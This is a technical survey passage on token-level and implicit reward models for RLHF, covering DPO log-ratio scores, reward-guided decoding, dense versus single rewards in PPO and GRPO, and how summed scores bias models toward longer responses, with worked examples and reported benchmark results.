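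The lost probability goes to unjudged responses outside the dataset. This is harmless if the model only ranks responses, since a shared decline cancels when they are compared, but it can hurt a model that also generates them. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, which trains on maths solutions labelled right or wrong, found that after many updates on one batch, the probabilities of good and bad examples could both drop sharply and make training unstable. It therefore uses the over-trained model only to supply token scores, as log-ratios to the old policy, and trains a second copy on those scores while keeping it close to the old policy.

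### Running totals as forecasts

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, use the log-ratios to score the steps of maths solutions. They start from a property of the running total q_t, the sum of the token scores so far:

q_t = β log E_ref[ exp(R/β) ], averaged over the ways the reference model might finish the response

The proof uses the constraint that, at each later token, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model is 1. The unwritten part of the response therefore contributes a factor of 1, leaving exp(q_t/β), so the running total is already a forecast of the final total. Nikulkov's TCRM required two extra penalties to get something similar from a linear layer, and the result was only approximate.

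The result holds for any two language models and any training loss, so it can't show that the forecast is accurate. It guarantees only that the running total agrees with the model's own final scores, which may be wrong. The forecast lies between the mean final reward and the maximum, closer to the mean when β is large and to the maximum when β is small. If half the possible endings have a reward of 1 and half have a reward of 0, the forecast is 0.97 at β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these bounds make the forecast more accurate than estimates from sampled endings, some of which are too low and others too high. But the bounds apply to the model's own reward, which need not reflect whether a solution is correct.

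Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 33,000 maths problems, each with eight solutions labelled by whether the final answer was right. They tried DPO and three other losses that use the same log-ratio reward: NCA, KTO and cross-entropy. KTO and cross-entropy don't need pairs. The trained model then chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by one of three language models. It scored each solution by its worst step and picked the one with the highest score. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions, and the accuracy of the same model when it solved problems itself.

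| Training loss | Choosing a solution | Writing a solution |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| NCA | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |

Taking one solution at random would give about 39%. Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling many ways to finish the solution, reached 47.8% on the same problems and solutions. It needed about 39 times as much computation for data collection and training as the cross-entropy version. DPO did better than Math-Shepherd with much less computation, but KTO did worse.

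The untrained model in the first row already reached 45.8% by scoring solutions with its own log-probabilities, so DPO added less than five points. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement, perhaps because the model had already learned what they contain. Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels were noisy and that their own training method may not have been the best.

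The last column shows that a good implicit reward model can be a poor policy. DPO produced the model that was best at judging responses but worst at generating them. Mathematically, the reward model and the policy are the same object, because the trained model is the best policy for its own reward under the KL penalty. But that reward is reliable only on responses like those in the training data, and the model can generate responses unlike them.

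### Reward models without a reference model

Computing log-ratios takes two language models. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, drop the reference model and use the log-probabilities themselves:

R(x, y) = Σ log π_r(a_t|s_t)

The model π_r is trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, after each response's total score is multiplied by a constant. It is called an autoregressive reward model because it scores each token based on the tokens before it.

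Any reward for whole responses can take this form. Given a reward R, we can define a distribution that gives each response a probability proportional to exp(R). The log-probability of a response then differs from R only by a constant that depends on the prompt. Since a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, its log-probability is the sum of its token log-probabilities, which serve as the token scores. Xu and colleagues prove that only one distribution fits each set of preferences. As with DPO, the theorem covers total scores, and the token scores are right only if the model has learned the correct totals for responses it wasn't trained on.

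Without a reference model, a token score has a different meaning. Suppose the starting model gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training changes them to 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios, multiplied by β = 0.1, are −0.012 and +0.069, so the second word scores higher, as it should, because training made it more likely. The plain log-probabilities are −0.22 and −1.61, so the first word scores higher. Plain log-probabilities mix what people prefer with what was already likely. They are also never positive, so an extra token can't raise the total.

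Yuan and colleagues found that dropping the reference model barely changed accuracy. A DPO model trained and used without it averaged 50.3% on the maths test, compared with 50.4% with it. They explain that a uniform reference model would only add a constant, which cancels. This is true only when the pieces of text have equal numbers of tokens, because the constant is added once per token. They also explain that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already learned from preferences, so dividing by its probabilities removed useful information. The untrained model's strong result suggests this too.

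Xu and colleagues want a reward model that can steer other language models without changing them. At each step, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities,

π(a_t|s_t) ∝ π_base(a_t|s_t) · π_r(a_t|s_t)^(1/β)

and then picks the next token. Since π_r has no fixed reference model, it can steer models of different sizes. The theorem doesn't fully carry over to this procedure. Rescaling the probabilities at every token generally gives a different distribution over whole responses from rescaling once at the end, because it ignores how the base model is likely to continue.

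It still worked well in a test on 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 preferred the steered model's responses 48.0% of the time and a DPO model's 45.1% of the time. In a comparison with ARGS, which steers by applying an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, GPT-4 preferred the steered model's responses 65.3% of the time and ARGS's 26.4% of the time. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) keep the sum of log-probabilities and extend the method to several objectives at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

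### Feeding the scores back into DPO

*TGDPO* uses one DPO model's token scores to train another. Let r̂_t be a token's score under the first model. In training the second, the token's log-ratio gets a weight of

1 + α r̂_t in the chosen response, and 1 − α r̂_t in the rejected one.

If α is 0.5 and a token scores 0.2, its weight is 1.1 in a chosen response and 0.9 in a rejected one, so the second model learns more from tokens whose scores agree with the response's label. A token with a negative score in a chosen response has a weight below 1. As long as that weight is positive, the loss still raises the token's probability, but less strongly, although *TGDPO* describes this as lowering the probability.

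The unequal weights also break the cancellation behind DPO, because each token now leaves a normalising term that doesn't cancel between the two responses. *TGDPO* drops these terms on the grounds that they don't depend on the policy, so removing them doesn't change which policy is best for a single pair. Over a dataset, however, the terms would change how strongly each pair pushes the policy. If the log-ratios are equal and the dropped terms add up to 2 in favour of the chosen response, the push should be 0.12, but without them it is 0.5. The method is therefore better seen as a weighted version of DPO than as an exact consequence of the Bradley-Terry model.

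The weighted method had a higher win rate than DPO in 11 of 12 comparisons, across four training set-ups and three benchmarks, with leads of 1.7 to 7.5 points. The exception was MT-Bench with one version of Llama 3 8B, where it won 45.0% and DPO won 46.3%. When *TGDPO* ran DPO until its loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 41.7% to 30.7%, while the weighted method reached 43.9% at that point.

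It is unclear how much of this comes from accurate token scores. Using scores from a weak DPO model, with a 34.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, led to a final win rate of 42.8%. Using scores from a better one, with a 41.7% win rate, led to 43.9%, and the two final results on Arena-Hard were identical. *TGDPO* presents this as robustness. The two DPO models may well rank tokens similarly even though one writes worse, or the details of the scores may hardly matter. Repeating the training with the scores shuffled among the tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

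### Evidence for credit assignment

The original evidence that DPO finds the important tokens was a set of texts with each token coloured by its score under a DPO model. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and inserted two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The wrong tokens stood out, while the scores of the others hardly changed, even between the two errors. Two more examples, with a false "busted knee" and a false "iPhone", gave similar results. Xu and colleagues show one similar coloured text for their reward model, in which "respect" and "kind" score high and "ignore" and "cruel" score low.

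These examples show that the scores can identify an error, but not how often they do. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and a salary of 250k directly contradicts the post. Rafailov and colleagues call the results qualitative and ask for a larger study. Some of the contrast may also come from the constraint on the scores, which keeps predictable words from scoring far above zero but lets unexpected words score far below it.

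Nikulkov's comparison with TCRM is a harder test. His implicit models did far better than ordinary reward models on half-responses, as one would expect if the constraint forces credit onto earlier tokens. On ProcessBench, however, his implicit model was far behind the best models trained on step labels. That model was trained on final answers, so the result doesn't directly measure DPO on preferences, but it suggests that log-ratios can show which partial response is better even when they can't reliably locate a mistake.

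## Do token-level rewards help in training or steering a language model?

Token scores may still work as rewards even if they can't reliably locate a mistake. Developers can use them to train a policy with a reward after every token instead of one at the end, or to steer the policy during generation without training it. Policies trained on learned token rewards have mostly outperformed policies trained on a single reward. But those experiments changed more than the timing of the reward, and timing alone matters less than one might expect.

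### How PPO turns rewards into updates

PPO estimates an advantage for each token the policy wrote, meaning how much better the response turned out than the policy could expect before that token. It makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. The estimate starts from the reward-to-go, the reward collected from token t onwards:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

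The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Here are the rewards-to-go for "It is Canberra." without discounting (γ = 1), leaving out the KL penalty, which is the same in both cases.

| Token | Token reward | Reward-to-go, token rewards | Reward-to-go, one final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| is | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Canberra | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| . | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

With one final reward, the full stop gets as much credit as "Canberra". With token rewards it gets only 0.2.

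The value model then predicts the reward-to-go before each token. Its prediction is V(s_t), and the surprise at one token is

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

PPO adds up these surprises, using a second parameter, λ, to reduce the weight of distant ones:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + …

If γ and λ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is G_t − V(s_t), the actual reward-to-go minus the predicted one. If λ is 0, the advantage is δ_t alone, which uses the value model's prediction in place of the actual rewards after the current token. A lower λ makes the advantages less noisy but more affected by the value model's errors.

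### Why the same total gives the same average gradient

Suppose the token rewards add up to the single reward R for every response, and γ = λ = 1. The gradient of the expected reward is

∇E[R] = E[ Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · R ]

At each token, split R into the rewards already collected, C_t = r_0 + … + r_(t−1), and the reward-to-go, G_t. The text so far determines C_t, so C_t is the same whichever token comes next. Its average contribution to the gradient is therefore zero:

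Σ_a π(a|s_t) ∇log π(a|s_t) · C_t = C_t · ∇ Σ_a π(a|s_t) = C_t · ∇1 = 0

Dropping C_t leaves the average gradient unchanged:

E[ Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · G_t ] = E[ Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · R ]

The left side is the gradient with token rewards, and the right side is the gradient with a single final reward. C_t and V(s_t) are both baselines, meaning they depend only on the past, so subtracting them doesn't change the average gradient.

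To check this with the Canberra example, suppose the policy has written "It is" and now writes "Canberra" with probability 0.7 or "Sydney" with probability 0.3. The update to the logit of "Canberra" is the credit times 0.3 if the policy writes "Canberra", and the credit times −0.7 if it writes "Sydney".

| Credit used | Update after "Canberra" | Update after "Sydney" | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
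| Final reward (1.7 or −0.7) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.504 |
| Reward-to-go (1.6 or −0.8) | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.504 |

The averages are equal. The token rewards give the noisier update here, so they don't guarantee lower variance either.

The proof requires each token's reward to depend only on the text up to and including that token. Splitting a finished response's reward among its tokens by attention breaks this condition. PPO takes several steps on each batch and limits how far they can move the probabilities, so the result is exact only for the first step on each batch.

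If token rewards improve training, the gain must come from lower variance, λ below 1, a better value estimate or a change in the total reward. The first three depend on errors in the value model, because when γ = 1 an exact value model gives the same advantages at any λ whether the reward arrives per token or all at the end. With a single final reward, an exact model predicts the whole total, so its prediction is C_t (the sum of the token rewards so far) plus what it would predict with token rewards. C_t grows by r_t at each token, so the change in prediction supplies the missing token reward, and δ_t is the same in both cases.

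In practice, value models are inexact, especially early in training. If the value model still outputs zero everywhere and λ is 0.95, a final reward 200 tokens away reaches the current token with a weight of 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A token-level reward reaches its own token immediately, at full weight. This benefit may fade as the value model improves.

### Token rewards against a single reward

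Yang and colleagues added a comparison on larger models to their paper in January 2025. For the set-up, they cite *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which reports the same comparison on two smaller models. Each cell below gives the single-reward result first and the token-reward result second.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
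|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Instruct 8B | 40.77%, 45.81% | 36.6%, 49.3% | 7.76, 7.93 |
| Llama-3 SFT 8B | 21.20%, 23.84% | 18.7%, 26.0% | 7.11, 7.13 |
| Phi3.1-mini SFT 3.8B | 19.39%, 22.48% | 19.5%, 23.2% | 7.26, 7.43 |
| Phi3-mini Instruct 3.8B | 27.05%, 27.82% | 31.3%, 27.2% | 7.46, 7.58 |

AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) and Arena-Hard (500 prompts) measure win rates against a reference model, and MT-Bench (80 conversations) gives a score out of 10. GPT-4o judged the responses. "SFT" marks a model that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

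Token rewards did better than a single reward in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The 12.7-point lead on Arena-Hard is too large to come from the choice of 500 prompts, although neither paper reports how much results vary between training runs. The MT-Bench differences are too small to mean much. For Llama-3 SFT, token rewards lead on AlpacaEval only after the correction for length. The raw win rates were 20.99% with a single reward and 20.87% with token rewards, but the token-reward policy wrote responses about a fifth shorter.

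These experiments do not isolate the effect of giving rewards more often. Yin and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each method. The single-reward model scored only the last token. The token-level model learned from the average of its token scores, but PPO then maximised their sum. The two policies therefore maximised different totals, so the equal-gradient result doesn't apply. The limit on the value model's updates also differed (0.25 for token rewards and 0.2 for the single reward). The published settings leave out λ, so we can't tell how much the timing of the rewards could have mattered.

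### Rewards for segments

Yin and colleagues think that tokens are too small to judge. Llama 3.1's vocabulary includes fragments such as "Brit", "cod" and "redd", whose contribution depends on how the word continues, and a left-to-right reward model scores each token without seeing the ones after it. The model could give the fragment zero and reward the token that completes the word, but it would have to learn to do this from labels on whole responses. Scoring larger units of text makes this unnecessary.

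Their unit is the segment, a short run of tokens that belong together. The tokens inside a phrase are usually easy to predict from the ones before, while the start of a new phrase is harder to predict. They measure this with the entropy of the supervised model's next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ_a p(a) log p(a)

A token starts a new segment if the entropy H is above a cutoff, which was 1.75 for the Phi models and 2.0 for Llama 3. With natural logarithms, 1.75 is the entropy of an even choice among about six tokens. A cutoff of 0 makes every token a segment, and a cutoff of 1,000 leaves one reward at the end. The two comparison models use these settings.

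The reward model scores each segment and learns from the average score over the response. During PPO, each segment's score goes through two more steps.

1. Normalise it by position. If p is the segment's position as a fraction of the response, the adjusted score is (r − Mean(p)) / Std(p). Both functions have the form w log p + b, and Yin and colleagues fit them on 60,000 examples from the preference data. Openings such as greetings tend to score low, so subtracting one overall mean would punish the policy for being polite.
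2. Split the adjusted score evenly among the segment's tokens.

Segment rewards beat both token rewards and a single reward on all three benchmarks and all three starting models. Their lead over token rewards was 1.3 to 3.7 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 4.4 to 6.8 points on Arena-Hard. The next table compares variants on Phi3-mini.

| Rewards during PPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average characters | Arena-Hard |
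|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 27.05% | 2,164 | 31.3% |
| One per sentence | 25.56% | 2,626 | 32.8% |
| One per token | 27.82% | 1,940 | 27.2% |
| One per segment, split evenly (full method) | 31.05% | 2,257 | 34.0% |
| Segment reward left on one token | 25.98% | 2,666 | 39.1% |
| Segment reward repeated on every token | 26.34% | 1,795 | 23.0% |
| Segment rewards without normalisation | 19.64% | 2,446 | 29.9% |
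| Segment rewards with one overall mean and spread | 17.34% | 2,420 | 31.3% |
| Segment model's average, given once at the end | 27.15% | 2,079 | 30.9% |
| Ordinary reward model applied to each segment | 14.39% | 691 | 11.1% |

Normalisation mattered at least as much as the choice of unit. Without it, segment rewards did worse than a single reward on both benchmarks. An entropy cutoff of 1.5, which gives shorter segments, led to a weaker policy than cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25.

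The closest thing to a test of reward density is a run that gives the segment model's average score once, at the end. It uses the same reward model as the full method and scores 3.9 points lower on AlpacaEval and 3.1 points lower on Arena-Hard. But the full method maximises a sum of normalised scores, so here too the total reward differs as well as its timing.

Splitting each segment's reward evenly among its tokens is a questionable choice. The last token of a ten-token segment may decide whether the segment is good, but its reward-to-go includes only a tenth of the segment's reward. The other nine tenths go to tokens that the policy had already written, which breaks the condition of the proof. Leaving the whole reward on one token keeps the same total, and it scored 5.1 points higher on Arena-Hard and 5.1 points lower on AlpacaEval, with responses 18% longer. Normalisation also breaks the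 condition, because p depends on the length of the finished response.

The difference is clearer on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Phi3-mini's accuracy was 81.6% before this training. It fell to 77.8% with a single reward per response, but rose to 87.3% with token rewards and 86.7% with segment rewards. When the segment model gave only its average score, at the end of the response, accuracy was 78.6%. Giving several rewards per response seems to have prevented the drop seen with a single reward, although the change in total reward could also explain this result.

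### Dividing a fixed reward among sentences

A method that keeps the reward model fixed avoids some of these confounds. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide an ordinary reward model's score first among the response's sentences and then among the tokens. They argue that people judge claims and sentences, so dividing a noisy response-level score directly into token rewards could amplify the noise.

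The division works in three steps.

1. Replace each sentence with several variants, and record how much the response's reward and the sentence's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) change. A regression on these changes gives each sentence an influence vector v_i, the direction of meaning in which the reward rises.
2. Give each sentence a share of the reward by Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It looks for positive weights β_i such that β_i u_i = 1 for every sentence, where u_i = v_i · Σ_j β_j v_j. The sentence's reward is u_i R / Σ_j u_j.
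3. Divide the sentence's reward among its tokens with a small network, which learns its weights during PPO.

If two sentences have unrelated influence vectors of lengths 2 and 1, the solution is β = (0.5, 1) and u = (2, 1), so the first sentence gets two thirds of the reward. Because the method sets a small positive minimum on u_i, every sentence gets a reward with the same sign as R. Splitting R in proportion to attention weights has the same drawback.

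Chen and colleagues rescale PPO's advantages by the token weights, within limits. This changes the gradient even though the shares add up to R, because halving a token's weight halves its rescaled advantage.

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on dialogue data. GPT-4o-mini preferred the result to that of ordinary PPO about 53% of the time, and preferred ordinary PPO 36.5% of the time. Against SCAR, which divides the reward by Shapley values, the figures were about 48% and 43.1%. Chen and colleagues also report steadier training over three runs. They found that when the learning rate was high, training was more likely to become unstable early on if rewards were divided only at the token level.

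The evidence that sentences are the right unit is weaker. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method beat a sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4%, but a token-only version by only about 49% to 41.6%. With a reward model as the judge, these two versions ranked in the opposite order. In the plotted training runs, the full method reached the highest reward but also drifted furthest from the reference model, so a comparison at equal drift would be more informative. Scoring the sentence variants also takes extra computation.

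### Denser rewards at equal cost

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, compared methods using equal compute and found no advantage from dense rewards. Their experiments use maths problems with checkable answers and step rewards estimated by sampling, rather than scores learned from preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models that sum per-token scores.

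GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without a value model. It samples several solutions to the same problem, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and computes one advantage per solution:

A = (R − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Every token in the solution gets this advantage. Singh and colleagues added a step reward. They cut each solution at five points, had the policy finish it k times from each cut, and used the share of correct completions as the value of the text so far. They then rewarded each of the six pieces with the change in value from its start to its end, which is a sampled estimate of the change in expected reward.

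With k = 4, the step reward scored 1.5 points higher than plain GRPO after the same number of updates on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the extra endings made up 91% of the tokens generated. On the same token budget, the step reward allowed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for plain GRPO. The table gives the difference in accuracy from plain GRPO, in percentage points.

| Method | Equal generated tokens | Equal training time |
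|---|---|---|
| Step reward, k = 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Step reward, k = 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| Step reward, k = 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Learned value, each piece credited with the change | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Learned value, subtracted from the final reward | +0.7 | −0.7 |

These comparisons stop when the faster method runs out of tokens. In a separate study, Singh and colleagues gave four step-reward variants as much training time as plain GRPO needed to use its whole budget. None outperformed plain GRPO. The two closest trailed by 1.1 points, though for one of them, the k = 1 reward, the gap was within the margin of error.

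A summed reward model avoids most of this extra computation because it produces all its token scores in the same pass that scores the response. The learned value models in the last two rows are a closer comparison, since they also need no extra endings. A small regression on the policy's hidden states predicted the chance of success, and fitting it added 23 to 24% to the training time. Even at equal token counts, these models changed accuracy by less than a point.

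A dense reward can do harm if it has too much weight, even when it pushes the model in a good direction. In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues normalised the step reward and added it to the ordinary advantage. With weights from 0.25 to 1, accuracy stayed within three points of plain GRPO's, but with a weight of 5 it ended 12.4 points lower. The step reward's update still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as an independent estimate of the best one, but the policy became more random and moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as with the low weights. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimising the reward.

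### Steering a model as it writes

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and use a reward model to influence each choice of token. The usual rule is

π(a|s) ∝ π_base(a|s) · exp( β R(s, a) )

R(s, a) is the reward of the text so far with the candidate token a added, and β sets the steering strength. This β multiplies the reward, unlike the β in the KL penalty, which divides it. If R is a sum of token scores, the earlier tokens' scores are the same for every candidate and cancel, leaving only the candidate's own score. Steering therefore depends on the differences between candidates' scores at one point in the text, and preferences between whole responses don't determine those differences.

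Suppose the base model has written "It is" and gives "Canberra" a 70% probability and "Sydney" 30%. With β = 1 and the original token scores of 1.4 and −0.9, steering raises "Canberra" to 96%. Moving 2.4 points from "Canberra" to the full stop leaves the total scores unchanged, but steering then lowers "Canberra" from 70% to 68%.

Rashid and colleagues prove that training a reward model only on full responses leaves its scores for partial responses arbitrary, so they train on prefixes. They compared their steering method, PARGS, with ARGS, which uses an ordinary reward model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred PARGS, followed by the share of ties.

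| Compared with | Reddit summaries, GPT2-large | Dialogue, Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 73%, 0% | 49%, 11% | 42%, 23% |
| DPO | 59%, 1% | 27%, 14% | 65%, 7% |
| Best of 10 responses | 55%, 0% | 36%, 11% | 29%, 19% |

PARGS beat ARGS on all three tasks, but some of its lead may come from sampling tokens at random from the steered probabilities, whereas ARGS always takes the top candidate. When PARGS also took the top candidate, its average reward on summaries was 2.06, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, and both scored −0.97 on dialogue. PARGS also beat DPO on UltraFeedback, but this is less impressive because DPO's average reward there (−0.57) was below the unsteered model's (−0.18). On the two tasks with 7-billion-parameter models, generating ten responses and picking the best worked better than steering.

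Steering takes less compute than generating ten responses and picking the best, which adds 900% to the compute needed to generate one. PARGS scores the ten most likely candidates at every token, which requires ten passes through the reward model. Rashid and colleagues estimate that this adds 47% when the reward model is about a twentieth of the size of Llama-2-7B.

A reward model built from log-probabilities, such as GenARM, scores the entire vocabulary in one pass per generated token. *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested GenARM on 300 dialogue prompts with GPT-4o as the judge. GenARM beat DPO by 49.6% to 45.1% and ARGS by 67.5% to 26.5%, close to the results in GenARM's own paper.

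LLMdoctor also objects to GenARM's training, arguing that the token scores must add up to a total that separates good responses from bad ones, so the model may give high scores to neutral words such as "and" just to reach it. LLMdoctor gets its token rewards another way.

1. Prompt the large model once to be helpful and once to be unhelpful, and compare the probabilities it gives to each token of a response in the preference data.
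2. Turn the absolute difference in log-probability into an importance between 0 and 1, and set small values to zero.
3. Make the reward positive if the token comes from a preferred response and negative if it comes from a rejected one.
4. Train a small model on these rewards, with a loss that requires its probabilities to be consistent over every stretch of the response.
5. Multiply the small model's token probabilities with the large model's to steer it.

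The absolute value discards useful information about which prompt makes a word more likely. A rude word in a preferred response may be much more likely under the unhelpful prompt, which gives it high importance. It then gets a high positive reward, because the sign comes entirely from the label on the whole response. The method avoids the fixed total, but it still can't give a negative reward to a bad word in a good response.

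In Shen and colleagues' tests, LLMdoctor beat GenARM by 58.5% to 34.3% and DPO by 57.8% to 35.8%. Setting small rewards to zero seems to have helped. With ties counted as half a win, LLMdoctor's win rate against DPO was 61.0% with this step and 56.6% without it.

A small model can also steer a much larger one. With a 7-billion-parameter guide, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 won 82.5% of length-controlled comparisons with a fixed 7-billion-parameter model. Training the large model with DPO instead gave 82.0%. The difference is well within sampling error, but using the guide didn't require training the large model.

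## Why can a summed score favour long responses, and what corrects it?

A summed reward model can favour long responses for three reasons. Its token scores may all be positive, so that every extra token adds reward. If people chose the longer response more often in the training data, its output layer may learn to add a small constant to each token's score. In an implicit reward model, the log-ratios average slightly above zero on the trained model's own text, so their sum tends to grow with the length of the response. Correcting one cause can leave the others in place.

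### Positive token scores

Yang and colleagues keep every token score between 0 and 1, so in their example of 5 and 15 tokens that all score 1, the longer response wins by 10 points whatever its content. More generally, suppose a short response has T_S tokens with an average score of m_S, and a long one has T_L tokens with an average score of m_L. The short response gets the higher total only if

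m_S / m_L > T_L / T_S

A 100-token answer therefore beats a 400-token answer only if its tokens score more than four times as high on average. The model can learn to give near-zero scores to the tokens of a rambling answer, but it has to do so despite the sum's bias towards length. Yang and colleagues point out that the sum suits robots that should walk or stand for as long as possible, because every extra step is a success. It suits summaries less well, because an extra word doesn't always improve them.

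*Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with this problem, which suggests search queries based on a user's history. A large language model labelled each word of a query 2 if it was relevant, 1 if it was irrelevant, and 0 if it was a separator such as a comma. A token-level reward model learned to predict these labels, and PPO then maximised the accumulated reward. If each word is one token, three relevant words earn 6, and adding two irrelevant words raises the total to 8. The reward model was trained on these labels rather than on pairwise preferences, but summing positive scores favours longer responses in either case.

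### A constant learned from the data

Allowing negative scores removes the first cause but not the second. With a linear output layer, r_t = w·h_t + b, the difference between the two rewards is

R_chosen − R_rejected = w·(Σ_chosen h_t − Σ_rejected h_t) + b(T_chosen − T_rejected)

Suppose b is 0.05 and two responses have equally good content, so the first term is zero. If one is 20 tokens longer, its reward is higher by 1, and the model predicts a 73% chance that it is preferred.

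Training fits b to the length gaps in the data. The average push on b is zero when

mean of (1 − p)(T_chosen − T_rejected) = 0

If length were the only feature the model used, this would be a logistic regression on the length gap ΔT = T_chosen − T_rejected. For small b, p is about 1/2 + bΔT/4, which gives

b ≈ 2 × mean(ΔT) / mean(ΔT²)

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures needed for a rough estimate of b. In a dataset of dialogues, preferred responses averaged 79.6 in length and rejected ones 75.7, with standard deviations of about 74. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, with standard deviations of about 14. If these are token counts and the two lengths in a pair are unrelated, b would be about 0.0007 for the dialogues and 0.014 for the summaries. Twenty extra tokens would then raise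 the chance of being preferred from 50% to 50.4% in the dialogues and to 57% in the summaries. If long responses tend to be paired with long ones, the differences in length within pairs are smaller and b is larger.

These biases are weak, but a summed model extends them to lengths that the data barely cover. At 0.014 per token, a summary with 100 extra tokens gains 1.4 points, which gives it an 80% chance of being preferred. The typical length gap in the summary data is about 20 tokens, so few labels would correct the model on a pair with a 100-token gap. A policy in training can easily write 100 extra tokens.

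Removing the bias b from the output layer doesn't solve the problem, because hidden states usually share a component h̄, and the layer adds w·h̄ to every token's score just as it would add b.

The constant does cancel in the other common designs. A last-token model adds b once to each response. An averaged model adds b at every token and then divides by the number of tokens:

(1/T_chosen) × T_chosen b − (1/T_rejected) × T_rejected b = b − b = 0

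Both designs can still learn to reward length from the hidden states. The final hidden state can carry information about how much text came before it, and the output layer can give that information a positive weight. In an averaged model, the per-token scores can rise with position. If r_t = ct, the average score is c(T − 1)/2, which grows with length.

### Drift in log-ratios

An implicit reward model can't add the same constant to every candidate token's score, but its average score per token is below zero on text the reference model generates and above zero on text the trained model generates.

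In the earlier example with two possible tokens, the average score per token was −0.022 for text generated by the reference model and +0.019 for text generated by the implicit model itself. Over 100 such tokens, the expected totals would be −2.2 and +1.9. Training changes the probabilities of most real tokens much less than this, but the signs are the same. An implicit model therefore tends to favour the shorter of two responses generated by the reference model and the longer of two responses that it generated itself.

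The sum also gives long responses more influence on DPO training. At β = 0.1, making every token of a chosen response 1% more likely raises its reward, and so its margin over the rejected response, by about 0.1 if it has 100 tokens and 0.3 if it has 300. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO's training is sensitive to length. Its modified version of DPO shortened responses by 10 to 40% and, according to the paper, improved performance.

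### Measurements of length bias

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from length. They trained Llama 7B with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between dialogue responses (RLCD). Their reward models gave one score per response rather than summing per-token scores.

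To separate length from other improvements, they sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. They also ran PPO with a reward that ignored content altogether:

R = 1 − |T/L − 1|

This reward is highest at a target length L, which was between 120 and 250 tokens. A simulated judge compared each trained policy with the model it started from.

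| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

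Length accounts for nearly all of the reward gain on WebGPT and most of it on RLCD. The share is lower on Stack, possibly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets. Any preference the judge has for long answers can explain at most part of this. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while choosing the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to write more descriptive text to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the win rates fell to between 51% and 58%.

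Responses also grew much longer in Park and colleagues' experiments with DPO, where the implicit reward is a sum. They trained Pythia 2.8B on the dialogues and the Reddit summaries, in which preferred responses were only 5% and 8% longer than rejected ones, respectively. The trained models' responses were about twice as long on average as those in the data. A smaller β, which lets the model move further from the reference model, made responses longer. However, total KL divergence and length were only weakly correlated across the trained models, so a model can move far from the reference model without writing much longer responses.

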